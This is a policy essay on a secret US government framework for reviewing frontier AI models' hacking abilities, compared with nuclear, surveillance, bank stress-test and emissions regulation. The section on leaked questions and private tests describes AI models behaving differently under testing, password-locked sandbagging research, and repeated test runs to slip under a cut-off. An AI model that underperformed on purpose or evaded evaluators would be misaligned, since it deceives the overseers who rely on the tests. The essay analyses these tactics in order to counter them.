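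### AI developers since June 2026

Anthropic's response to that directive went further than the letter required. The company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans in the United States who could lawfully have kept using them, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. This resembles Netscape's experience more than that of the company that stripped out its encryption, because Anthropic understood whom it had to exclude but had no practical way to exclude only them.

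Fable's new classifier also blocks some harmless coding work, which is a sign of a weaker product. As with encryption, some of the people who lose out are trying to make their systems safer. But Anthropic was responding to a specific complaint about its safeguards, so this doesn't show how developers behave when they are guessing at a classified threshold.

Developers have also been showing officials their models before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and Astra. Encryption companies did the same with their designs. Executive Order 14409 makes an early answer easier to get than it was in the 1990s, though the answer may not hold if the model improves before release.

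Large AI companies have been more willing to complain than the encryption firms were. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly criticised the government's actions in June. The autumn launches brought fewer complaints, perhaps because the process had improved or companies had decided complaining was unwise. The National Research Council's committee learned what companies thought by promising them confidentiality, and nobody has published a similar inquiry into the AI framework.

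No leading American developer has publicly moved its work abroad because of the order. Moving would be harder for a company that depends on large data centres than it was for a software firm. Customers can more easily switch to a foreign model, which is the risk Hammond raised about Europe.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer could also avoid review by not releasing its best model. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". The order provides for government access before a developer releases a model to outsiders, so that provision may never apply to a model that only the developer's staff use. The June directive had a similar gap, because it named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not their successors. The institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor later that month without facing controls on it.

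The institute estimates that in early 2026 leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The gap has ordinary reasons, since developers need time to train a model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Some developers have little need to release anything soon. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had never released a model when the institute wrote.

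The institute worries that a foreign government could steal such a model and gain hacking abilities better than those of American defenders, or that an employee could misuse it. It also points out that companies use their best models to speed up their own AI research. An AI developer can therefore benefit from a model it never sells, whereas a software company that shelved a strong encryption product usually lost the revenue.

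The institute does not identify any developer that has held back a model to avoid review. Most developers also need sales to pay for computing power, which limits how long they can wait. A developer that wanted to avoid review might wait longer if it suspected that a hidden threshold covered its model, but a published threshold might also lengthen the wait. A developer whose model fell below a published threshold could at least release the model with confidence.

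The institute suggests three ways to close the gap. Officials could interpret the order's phrase "under development" to cover internal models, the president could require leading companies to submit them, or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best models can do. The review would begin as soon as a model matched or beat the company's previous best on the classified benchmark. Requiring submission would need a legal basis other than a voluntary framework.

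All three proposals have a practical problem that the institute does not address. A company can't tell when a model has beaten its previous best on a test the company isn't allowed to run. Either government testers would have to examine models throughout training, or the company would have to rely on its own hacking tests and hope the results matched the NSA's. Monthly reports based on the company's own tests would be the easiest to arrange and would not require the NSA to reveal anything.

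Officials may already have dealt with internal models in the framework they finished in August. A company at the August briefing presumably knows whether it has to submit an internal model, but a developer that was not invited would have to guess from the order's words "under development". It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise of early access to future models includes any that it never plans to release.

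## Whether it is enough that the regulated companies know the rule

The government could end much of this guessing by briefing developers in private. A company that has been told the threshold and the review terms can't easily claim it lacked fair notice, and US law lets agencies enforce some unpublished rules against people who actually knew about them. Nuclear regulators have worked roughly this way for decades.

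### The attack a nuclear plant must be able to repel

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design basis threat has a public part and a protected part. The public part, an ordinary federal regulation, requires operators to prepare for an assault by well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed", may strike in several groups at once and may have help from an employee. Operators must also plan for truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks. The regulation omits the number of attackers, a full list of their weapons and the size of the bombs.

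Operators get those details in separate documents. Most are "Safeguards Information", which is not classified, although federal law protects it much as it protects classified information. Readers must need the information for their work and normally have to pass a background check. The people who plan a plant's defences can therefore read the standard they have to meet, without attackers being able to look up the size of the force it assumes.

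To check compliance, the commission stages a mock attack at each plant at least once every three years. A trained team with laser equipment instead of live ammunition tries to reach machinery whose loss could damage the reactor. Inspectors watch the exercise while a separate shift of guards handles the plant's actual security. If the attackers win, the operator must correct the weakness or add temporary protection before the inspectors leave. The commission reports to Congress every year and publishes a version of the report, so outsiders can learn how many plants failed but not how the attackers got in.

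Outsiders can challenge the public part of the rule. When the commission revised the regulation in 2007, it published a proposal, took comments and decided not to include attacks by aircraft. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and a group of people living near a Californian plant asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the rule. The commission answered that stopping hijacked planes was a job for the military and the aviation authorities, and that plants already had to limit the damage from large fires and explosions. The court upheld the rule in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009).

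The groups lost, but they got a public answer to a serious question because anyone could see that the regulation left out aircraft. They could not have brought the same case over a missing weapon, because the list of weapons is in the protected part.

### What auditors found in the protected part

The commission had dropped some proposed weapons a few years earlier. After the September 2001 attacks, its threat assessment staff drew up a tougher design basis threat, which the commission imposed by order in 2003. GAO's auditors, who could read the protected details, reviewed the process in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

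They thought the process was generally logical. The staff had based their recommendations on what terrorists had shown they could do, and plants ultimately had to defend against more attackers, more kinds of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. But the staff had also asked the nuclear industry and others to comment on a draft. The industry objected to some proposals, including certain weapons, and the staff then changed some of their recommendations.

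Officials told GAO that they had made the changes after analyzing intelligence further. GAO concluded that the process made it look as if they had fitted the threat to what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, though it did not accuse them of lying. A regulator may have good reasons to consider what private guards can manage, but that is a separate question from how well armed terrorists are likely to be, and the two are easy to confuse in a document that few people can read.

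GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, so that the people assessing the threat would not also negotiate over it. It also wanted the commissioners to have explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could be expected to defeat.

Private disclosure gave the companies fair notice of the rule and also an advantage in shaping it. The companies had to pay for the guards and could argue for a weaker rule, while residents near the plants, who would probably have argued for a stronger one, didn't know which weapons anyone had proposed.

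GAO could catch this because the nuclear system lets some people outside the regulator and the companies read the restricted information. The commission's rules exempt members of Congress, GAO staff and state governors from the fingerprint checks that others must pass, if they need the information. They can't tell the public what they have seen, but they don't work for the industry.

### Yahoo's challenge to an order it could not fully examine

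Plant operators get the details they need to comply, but Yahoo had to decide whether to obey a surveillance order without seeing everything that was supposed to make it lawful.

The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the government order American companies to help it collect the messages of people it believed were abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. Officials sent Yahoo such orders that November. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the surveillance would also pick up Americans' messages and violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

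The government replied that its internal procedures protected Americans by governing how officials chose targets and handled any American's messages they collected. It showed the procedures to the FISA court, but Yahoo's lawyers could not read all of them. In April 2008 Judge Walton ordered Yahoo to comply. When Yahoo still refused during its appeal, the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Yahoo began complying in May.

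Yahoo appealed to the FISA court's review court, which ruled for the government in August. But the court let Yahoo argue on behalf of its customers, who couldn't have sued because they didn't know about the orders. This is the case's best evidence for private disclosure, since a company that knows the rule can sometimes defend people who don't.

But the judges also faulted Yahoo for not showing an "egregious risk of error", though it could hardly have shown one in procedures it had not fully read. They accepted the government's assurance that it kept no database of Americans' messages collected incidentally, and noted that no evidence contradicted it. Under Section 702, which replaced the 2007 law, agencies do keep such messages and search them.

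The court published a redacted opinion in January 2009 that omitted Yahoo's name. Other companies could read that a company had fought and lost, but they did not know whom to ask about it until the name came out in 2013.

An AI developer could end up in a similar position if officials told it the threshold but not how they had scored its model. It would know the rule but be unable to show that officials had misapplied it. A developer would also have less reason than Yahoo to speak for the public. Yahoo and its customers wanted roughly the same thing, but a developer that thinks the threshold is too lenient has no commercial reason to say so.

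### The communications provider Congress would not name

In 2022 another company persuaded the FISA court that it did not have to obey a surveillance order, because it wasn't an "electronic communication service provider" under the law's definition. The review court agreed the next year. The company's name and type of business are redacted in the published opinions, but the New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned data centres.

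The government asked Congress to close the gap. A narrow amendment would have had to name the type of business, and officials considered that type classified. In April 2024 Congress instead extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store messages. It made exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and some other places. Critics pointed out that the wording could still cover an office landlord or a company that repairs wireless routers.

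The Justice Department promised to use the new definition only for the type of company in the court case. But an ordinary business could not check whether it was that type, and a later administration could drop the promise. Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that the wording needed work, and his committee approved a narrower version later that year. Even that version would have identified the businesses only by reference to the redacted court opinions. Congress left the narrower version out of the final defence bill in December 2024, so the broad definition stayed in the law.

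The definition lapsed with the rest of Section 702 in June, but it may still matter to companies that had already received orders, since collection can continue for now. If Congress renews Section 702, it will have to decide whether to restore the wide definition.

The company in the court case knew exactly how the law applied to it. Its win led lawmakers to pass a new law that used vague public wording to cover a secret target, which left thousands of other businesses less sure of their legal position.

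### Who has read the AI framework

The AI framework's undefined phrase "state-of-the-art" may be vague for a similar reason. Even the companies at the August briefing may have learned more about the procedure than about the threshold.

Accounts differ on which companies have seen the framework. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and that the administration said it was talking to "many more" companies. But on the day of the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. Both reports could be true if officials had circulated only part of the draft or changed it afterwards.

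The guests included "a variety of smaller companies", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), but a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. A month later, Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) that smaller and open-source companies had generally been excluded from the talks. Supporters of open models had some representation through Nvidia, which sent staff and whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates open-source AI. But Nvidia mainly sells chips, so its interests may differ from those of a small laboratory that gives its models away.

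Axios reported that companies at the meeting learned that a model would stay in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used it, and that their employees' access would be limited. Officials also encouraged them to submit models that were nearly ready for release. A developer whose engineers use a new model every day would want to plan for a month of limited access. Developers who weren't at the meeting know about this only because people who attended talked to reporters.

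Officials also told the companies in private that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal. Few of the developers with the most at stake in that decision were there to comment. If officials did extend the framework, they would have to explain what reviewing a model before release could achieve when anyone can download and alter it afterward.

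This unequal access could also weaken the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry concern that companies without a briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. A small company may hesitate to ask the NSA about its model if it can't read the conditions that determine what happens next.

The early comments from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raise the same problem GAO found in nuclear security. Outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final version, and no auditor has published a review of how officials handled the comments.

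### Customers and investors

Several people who depend on frontier models but don't build them gave sworn statements for Protect Democracy's lawsuit. They all wanted the court to order disclosure, so they had a reason to describe the effects of secrecy as serious, but some of the effects they describe are specific.

Legion LegalTech was using Fable 5 to develop its litigation software. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), the company's founder says he had four large projects under way in June when he discovered that the model had stopped working. Neither the government nor Anthropic had warned him. He adds that switching models sets development back by weeks because his engineers tune their software to a particular model's behaviour. Legion dropped its lawsuit after the government withdrew the directive.

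Rothrock now has to decide whether to move some of his small team onto back-up systems. All the company's developers except him are in Canada, so he also wants to know whether the framework restricts access by nationality. His customers are lawyers with court deadlines, and when they ask if the service could disappear overnight, he can't answer them.

Publishing the framework might not give him an answer either, since the June directive did not come from it. A customer in his position mainly needs to know whether officials can still withdraw a model without notice, and even the full text of the framework might not cover that.

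The investor Chavez (2026) writes in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* that he built data companies while Europe and the United States were introducing strict privacy laws, and that he could design products to meet those laws because he could read them. Some of his companies existed only because the laws created a need for them. He says he has never before, in more than 25 years, had to found companies under a framework that only the government and some undisclosed participants could read.

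He thinks secrecy favours established companies, because start-ups have no government-relations staff and can't compete for a place on a list with unpublished criteria. About 100 organisations were on the list of those that got Mythos back early in June. That argument is convincing even though he can't name a start-up that failed because of the framework. He is less convincing when he says secrecy "severely impedes" his firm's software for choosing between models. The software depends on how the models perform, and he doesn't explain which part of the framework would contain that information.

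### Outside evaluators, states and allies

Secrecy creates a more direct problem for companies that test AI systems or certify their safety. In a statement quoted in Protect Democracy's brief, Griff Bohm, who invests in such companies, said that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule if they know what it is, but not on an unknowable one. A testing company that guesses at the government's requirements may have to rebuild its product when it sees them. Officials could help these companies by publishing the framework's security and record-keeping requirements, even if they kept the benchmark's tasks secret.

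An article by Merve Hickok, quoted in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026), points out that most cybersecurity staff at companies running critical infrastructure will not know how a model scored either. They might prepare differently if they knew that the NSA thought a model could break into systems like theirs. Trusted partners may get such a warning, but officials have not said how a hospital or a water company would become one.

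State legislators have to write laws alongside the framework. Josh Becker, a California state senator, supported a bill to set up a commission that would designate independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. The scheme would be voluntary, like the federal framework. The organisations might set standards for cybersecurity, how independently a model can act and whether someone could steal it. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, Becker (2026) writes that lawmakers should decide before the final vote whether to follow the federal approach or depart from it, and that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see".

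He also worries that federal officials will claim that their policy overrides state law. An unpublished voluntary framework would be a weak basis for that claim, since overriding a state law normally requires a federal statute or regulation. But the possibility of a lawsuit can make legislators cautious, and they can't judge how seriously their law would conflict with the framework without reading it.

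Becker contrasts this with how California handled its own bill. Consumer advocates had the text, so they could object to a provision on companies' legal liability. Legislators removed the provision in public, and the advocates withdrew their opposition. In the nuclear case, the objection that GAO traced came from the industry.

Allied governments don't know whether they can become trusted partners, according to Axios. The European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. An ally that isn't a trusted partner would get no early access to a model with strong hacking abilities, so it couldn't use the model to prepare its own networks before everyone else had it.

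### Which objections a private briefing answers

A private briefing can deal with the fair notice objection, as it does for nuclear operators, but the AI briefings so far have been too selective. The commission knows every company it regulates because nobody can run a reactor without a licence, but no one can list all the companies that might build a covered model next year. Officials would therefore have to offer the same briefing to any serious developer that asked, and include the threshold as well as the procedure. Enough of each company's technical staff would also need clearances for the company to use what it learned. Then a developer could hardly complain of unfair surprise, and small companies would have much less reason to complain about favouritism.

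Customers, investors and states need less information than a developer does. A customer could plan reasonably well if it knew whether a model had passed its review and how much warning it would get before losing access. Similarly, a plant's neighbours can learn from the public part of the design basis threat what kinds of attack the plant must withstand, but not the numbers. The public learns little from the order except that it concerns cyber capability.

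Briefing more companies would not remove the risk that they shape the rule to suit themselves, and might increase it, since more of them could lobby for a lenient threshold. Congress could reduce this risk with a review like GAO's of the nuclear rule, in which auditors with clearances compare the draft framework with the final one and publish what they can about who asked for which changes. They might find, as GAO did, that the process was mostly sound.

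Auditors could not answer the objection that citizens should be able to judge for themselves. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the coalition letter, as saying that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. That goes a little too far, since the protected part of the nuclear rule seems to make plants safer. But people who live near a plant know that the rule exists, roughly what it demands and how many plants fail the test. They could also sue the commission for leaving out aircraft. Voters won't be able to do any of this with the AI framework until the government publishes a general version of the rule, no matter how many developers officials brief.

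## Whether hiding a test prevents gaming

A supporter of classification could accept every complaint about fairness and still object that a test stops working once the people taking it know how it works. Briefing every serious developer would reveal the threshold to the companies with the most reason to defeat it. Regulators of banks and cars have had to decide how much of their tests to publish. An agency can hide the test items, the quantity the test measures, or the cut-off at which a rule begins to apply, and the evidence for hiding each differs.

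### How secrecy changes a bank's choices

Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run "stress tests" on large banks. It imagines a severe recession, uses statistical models to project each bank's losses, and checks whether the bank would still have enough capital, meaning the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. For years it published only a broad description of the models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks "in areas not well-captured by the stress test".

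*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines when it helps for a regulator to keep its stress-test model secret. In the paper, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its own model. The bank always prefers the risky asset because other people would bear part of the damage if the bank collapsed. Society benefits from the risky asset only if its value in a crisis is high enough.

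A bank that chooses the safe asset always passes the test. A bank that chooses the risky one passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it has to swap the risky asset for the safe one and also suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price. Let p be the bank's chance of passing, u its gain from keeping the risky asset and c the cost of failing. In the 2020 working paper, Leitner and Williams show that the bank takes the risk when

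p × u − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0.

If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, p is either 1 or 0. A bank that knows it will pass buys the risky asset even when it knows the asset is dangerous and the regulator has missed the danger. The economists call this a "green light" in a summary on a Duke University blog.

If the regulator hides its estimate, the bank has to rely on what it knows about the asset. A sound asset will probably look sound to the regulator too and pass, while a dangerous one will probably fail. The bank therefore avoids the worst risks, but it may also avoid good ones. If it would gain 2 from the risky asset and lose 3 by failing, it will invest only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of passing. If it would lose 8 by failing, it needs an 80 per cent chance, and it will turn down some assets that society would have wanted it to buy.

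When the pass mark is fixed, secrecy is better than disclosure if it mostly stops bad investments, and worse if it scares the bank away from too many good ones. If the regulator can set the pass mark freely, secrecy is always better than full disclosure, because the regulator can lower the mark to make a cautious bank more willing to invest. But when one mark has to apply to very different banks, disclosure can be better, because a mark low enough to reassure a cautious bank will also encourage a reckless one.

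The regulator can sometimes do even better by telling the bank about its estimate only when the estimate is very high. The bank would then invest too freely in those assets but be more careful with everything else. This works best when the bank has a strong appetite for risk and loses little by failing the test.

In every version, the bank knows the pass mark. The regulator hides only the result its model would produce, so the theory supports hiding the NSA's tasks but gives no reason to hide the threshold.

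Leitner and Williams's analysis also exposes a problem with the AI order, which lets a developer ask before release whether its model is covered. In their analysis, telling the bank only whether it will pass has the same effect as revealing the whole estimate. A developer that privately suspects its model is dangerous can go ahead with the release once it hears that the model isn't covered. A delay would also hurt some developers much more than others, and disclosure can work better than secrecy when one threshold applies to such different developers. But these results are about a hypothetical bank with two assets, and they don't show how large the effects would be for AI.

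### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

In 2019 the Fed began to publish more about its models, including how they treated some hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still kept much of the detail secret. A year later it started using the results of these partly secret models to help set each bank's "stress capital buffer", which is capital the bank must hold on top of the minimum.

The Fed announced on 23 December 2024 that it would propose disclosing its stress-test models. Industry groups sued that month anyway. Hintze (2026) reports their complaint that the opaque models produced volatile results. Their legal argument resembled the case against secret law. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms and banks, argued in a joint letter that the models have the force of law, so the Fed had to disclose them and take comments. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing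 Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) noted that the two sides later asked the court to pause the case.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve released the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) also proposed taking public comments every year on the recession scenarios and on any important change to the models. The Fed admitted that banks might move into assets whose risks the models understated. If many did so at once, they would all be exposed to the same mistake. The Fed still judged disclosure worthwhile because outsiders could find errors and banks could plan their lending better.

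Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would buy temporary protection against losses but be unable to maintain it in a real crisis. He also expected them to object to the parts of the models that raised their requirements and stay quiet about the parts that were too lenient. He added that the Fed could not "un-disclose" the models if disclosure turned out badly.

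Barr pointed out that the Fed had not tried to estimate how much gaming would lower capital. He said changes to three groups of models would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. But that increase came from the Fed's modeling choices, not from gaming, and the Fed expected a change to another model to offset most of it.

The Fed proposed ways to limit gaming that did not depend on hiding the models. It would test each bank's balance sheet as of 30 September and publish the scenarios in October, too late for the bank to rearrange its holdings. For trading losses, it would choose a date from a whole year instead of a five-month window, so that looking safe for part of the winter would not be enough. Banks may have been doing something like this for years. The Fed's footnotes cite a 2019 trade press article, "How banks game stress tests", from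 a time when the models were still mostly secret. Secrecy couldn't prevent this kind of gaming because the banks knew roughly when the Fed would look.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026) replied in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that he had warned that public comment would make the tests stagnate, and that this was already happening.

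That June's test showed the smallest fall in the banks' total capital since 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). Gaming could explain the result, since the models had been public for eight months, but so could a mild scenario or healthier banks. Barr had already called the proposed scenario mild by past standards.

The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by a vote of six to one, with Barr dissenting. The Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) says that banks with large trading businesses will now face two market shocks each year, and that the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's results over two years. Nobody will know for some time whether publication has made the tests weaker.

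An older case suggests that a published test may fail mainly because it becomes outdated. Before 2008, a US regulator ran a stress test on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee American mortgages. The regulator had written the test's model into a published regulation and did not update it as the mortgage market changed. Both companies still passed in the months before the government rescued them. An AI threshold could become outdated much faster.

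### How Volkswagen beat a published test

American car regulators published both the limit and the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars were allowed to emit at most 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. To check this, a technician ran the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

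Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem in 2014 without looking for fraud. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory but emitted about 5 to 35 times the limit on the road. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before it admitted to the software in September 2015.

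Volkswagen's cheating is good evidence that companies will game a test they can predict, even at great legal risk, but poor evidence for hiding the limit. The researchers could see that something was wrong because they knew how much pollution the law allowed. If the limit had been classified, they would have had high readings but no way to tell whether the cars were breaking the law.

In its response, the EPA also told carmakers that it would add new driving tests and would not describe them in advance, but it kept the limit public.

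Keeping the test's pattern of speeds secret might not have been enough to catch Volkswagen, because the software could still detect a test from the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. The road test worked because the software could not detect that the car was being tested. AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The NSA could do something similar to the road test by buying access to a released model as an ordinary customer and checking whether it performs like the version the developer submitted.

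### Leaked questions and private AI tests

An AI model can memorise the answers to a benchmark, a problem that car tests don't have. One of the best-documented examples is SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug, which should have been difficult without seeing the code. Accuracy reached 76 per cent on the benchmark, but no more than 53 per cent on similar projects outside it. The fame of the benchmark's projects may explain some of the difference, but memorisation is the most likely explanation for much of it.

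OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, after finding that the leading models, including its own, could reproduce the original human fix or task details for some problems. It also found that many of the tasks the models kept failing had faulty marking.

This is strong evidence for keeping test items private, but for a different reason than supporters of classification usually give. Leaked answers raise scores, which would hurt a developer trying to stay below a threshold. The NSA might decide that a model is covered because it had memorised some published attacks rather than because it could devise new ones.

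Hiding the test items does less to stop a developer that wants its model to fail. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide certain kinds of dangerous knowledge unless the user supplied a password. They trained on questions they had generated, and the models also did badly on a separate benchmark not used in training. A developer could try the same thing with hacking knowing only the subject of the NSA's tasks, and the order makes that subject public. No evidence suggests that any company has done this to avoid review, and one that did would risk exposure as soon as customers used the full model.

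Private test sets also stop working if developers can take the test often enough. Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to leak, because visitors write their own. They compare two anonymous answers, and the site ranks models from those comparisons. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that does this can choose to publish only its best result, which may partly reflect luck.

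A developer trying to avoid a threshold could do the reverse, as it could with the testing portal that Hammond proposed. If a model's score varies slightly between runs and each run has a 10 per cent chance of falling below the cut-off, the chance that at least one of seven independent runs does so is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. The published order sets no limit on how often a developer may ask about a model. The NSA could deal with this fairly easily by counting the highest score among similar versions.

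It also matters who can see a private test. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps off the internet. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had no evidence that OpenAI had trained on them, and it kept some problems back to check. A developer that runs its own model during a test can also record the questions. The NSA would therefore need to test models on computers it controls, or accept that each test will reveal some of its tasks to the developer.

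### Items, quantity and cut-off

Hiding an AI test's items is reasonable because leaks distort the scores and developers can understand what the rule is about without seeing the exact tasks. But it also prevents outsiders from finding faults in the test, as Dreadnode did with Cybench. The NSA could reduce this problem by letting a few cleared outside experts check the tasks.

There is much less reason to hide what a test measures. Carmakers needed to know which pollutant the law restricted before they could design cleaner engines, and banks have always known that the Fed was projecting their capital. The AI order could give more detail, such as whether the test covers finding flaws or breaking into whole networks. That would help a dishonest developer a little, but it would also tell an honest one which abilities need safeguards.

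The cut-off is the hardest of the three to judge, because companies sometimes aim just below a published number. After the October 2022 controls on chip exports, Nvidia began selling Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip whose slower connections to other chips put it under the published limit. The Commerce Department rewrote the rule a year later.

But Nvidia could measure its chip exactly as the government did. A developer that knew the NSA's cut-off but not its tasks could only run its own hacking tests and guess how the scores compared. Hiding the tasks therefore already gives most of the protection that a hidden cut-off is supposed to give. A secret cut-off would add some protection if the developer's own tests closely predicted the NSA's results. The developer might then leave a wider margin, as some encryption companies did, but the secret cut-off would also hold back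 some harmless models, which is the excessive caution that Leitner and Williams describe.

### Whether the cut-off would reveal what the NSA can do

Supporters of classification also worry that an adversary might learn something about American intelligence from the number. The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government adopted in 1977, raised the same worry. IBM had designed it with advice from the NSA, and neither would explain how the designers had chosen certain tables inside it. Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness.

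Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that the tables protected the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack that IBM and the NSA knew about and other researchers did not. If they had published their criteria, other countries could have worked out the method and used it against many other ciphers. Academic researchers did not publish the method until about 1990, so the secrecy protected an advantage for more than a decade. It also left people suspicious of the tables, even though they made the cipher stronger.

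The designers' criteria resemble the NSA's tasks and its reasons for choosing them. The closest thing to a cut-off was the cipher's 56-bit key length, which was public from the start. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman used it in 1977 to estimate that a machine costing $20 million could try every key in about a day. But their estimate relied on the likely cost of computer chips, and they learned nothing secret about the NSA's methods from the key length.

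No public example shows an adversary learning about an intelligence capability from an AI threshold. The government's October warning of grave damage was about the framework, not the threshold. Still, the wording of a threshold could plausibly reveal such a capability. A bare percentage would reveal little, but "able to take over a regional power grid's control system without help" might suggest that the NSA had found such systems easy to enter.

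Even that wording would be hard for an adversary to interpret. A low cut-off could mean that American networks are weak, or only that officials are cautious. Developers already publish many of their models' results on hacking tests, so an adversary can estimate what the models can do. From the cut-off, it would mainly learn how much of that ability the NSA considers dangerous. That knowledge would also lose value quickly. The secret behind the Data Encryption Standard lasted until outsiders discovered the same attack, and an adversary would learn little from a cut-off once models well above it were on general sale.

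## Which parts of an AI threshold could be published

An AI threshold rule has at least seven parts: the danger it addresses, the ability it measures, the cut-off, the test items, the procedure and deadlines, the reasons for each decision, and the overall results. The government could publish some of these and withhold the rest, but a published part helps a developer only if it is specific enough to act on.

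California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) offers a useful way of judging that. The law covers developers that train models with more than a certain amount of computing. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple this is to work out, and whether anyone else can check. The classified threshold does badly on all three, although a developer can at least ask the NSA before releasing a model.

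### The danger and the ability

The order already discloses the danger in general terms, and officials could describe it more exactly without helping an attacker. Some AI companies do this in their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. That wording specifies who would get the help and what they could do with it. A cyber version might describe a model that lets someone with no hacking experience shut down a hospital's computers. Russia and China would learn nothing from it, because criminals have attacked hospitals this way for years.

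Officials could also describe the ability they measure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this in its published evaluations of AI models' cyber abilities.

From a description of that kind, a reader can learn roughly what a model can do without learning how to break into any particular company. The NSA could also publish its test conditions, such as whether it switches off a model's safeguards and how many attempts it allows. A developer could then run its own hacking tests under the same conditions.

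The comparison with Britain isn't perfect. The institute's results don't trigger an American review, so developers have less reason to game its tests. The NSA may also use attack techniques that nobody else knows about, in which case even naming the type of attack could reveal something about them. That would justify leaving some types of task out of a public description, but not all of them.

### Public cut-offs

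Lawmakers who want a public cut-off have mostly chosen computing power. The EU's line is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26. The National Law Review explains that California's SB 53 requires any developer that has trained a model above the line to publish a report when it releases a new one, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that bases its threshold on spending instead. It would cover any organisation that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

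These limits are easy to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before it starts, and an auditor can check afterwards. But the limits are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and they are probably getting worse. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. A model trained with less than that falls outside California's definition of a frontier model, however good it is at hacking.

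Kaplan said "most", and he included some of the models that had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one user worried that the figure undermines any plan to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Another replied that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, California's threshold would still cover the models that alarmed officials in June, but perhaps not an equally capable successor trained with less computation.

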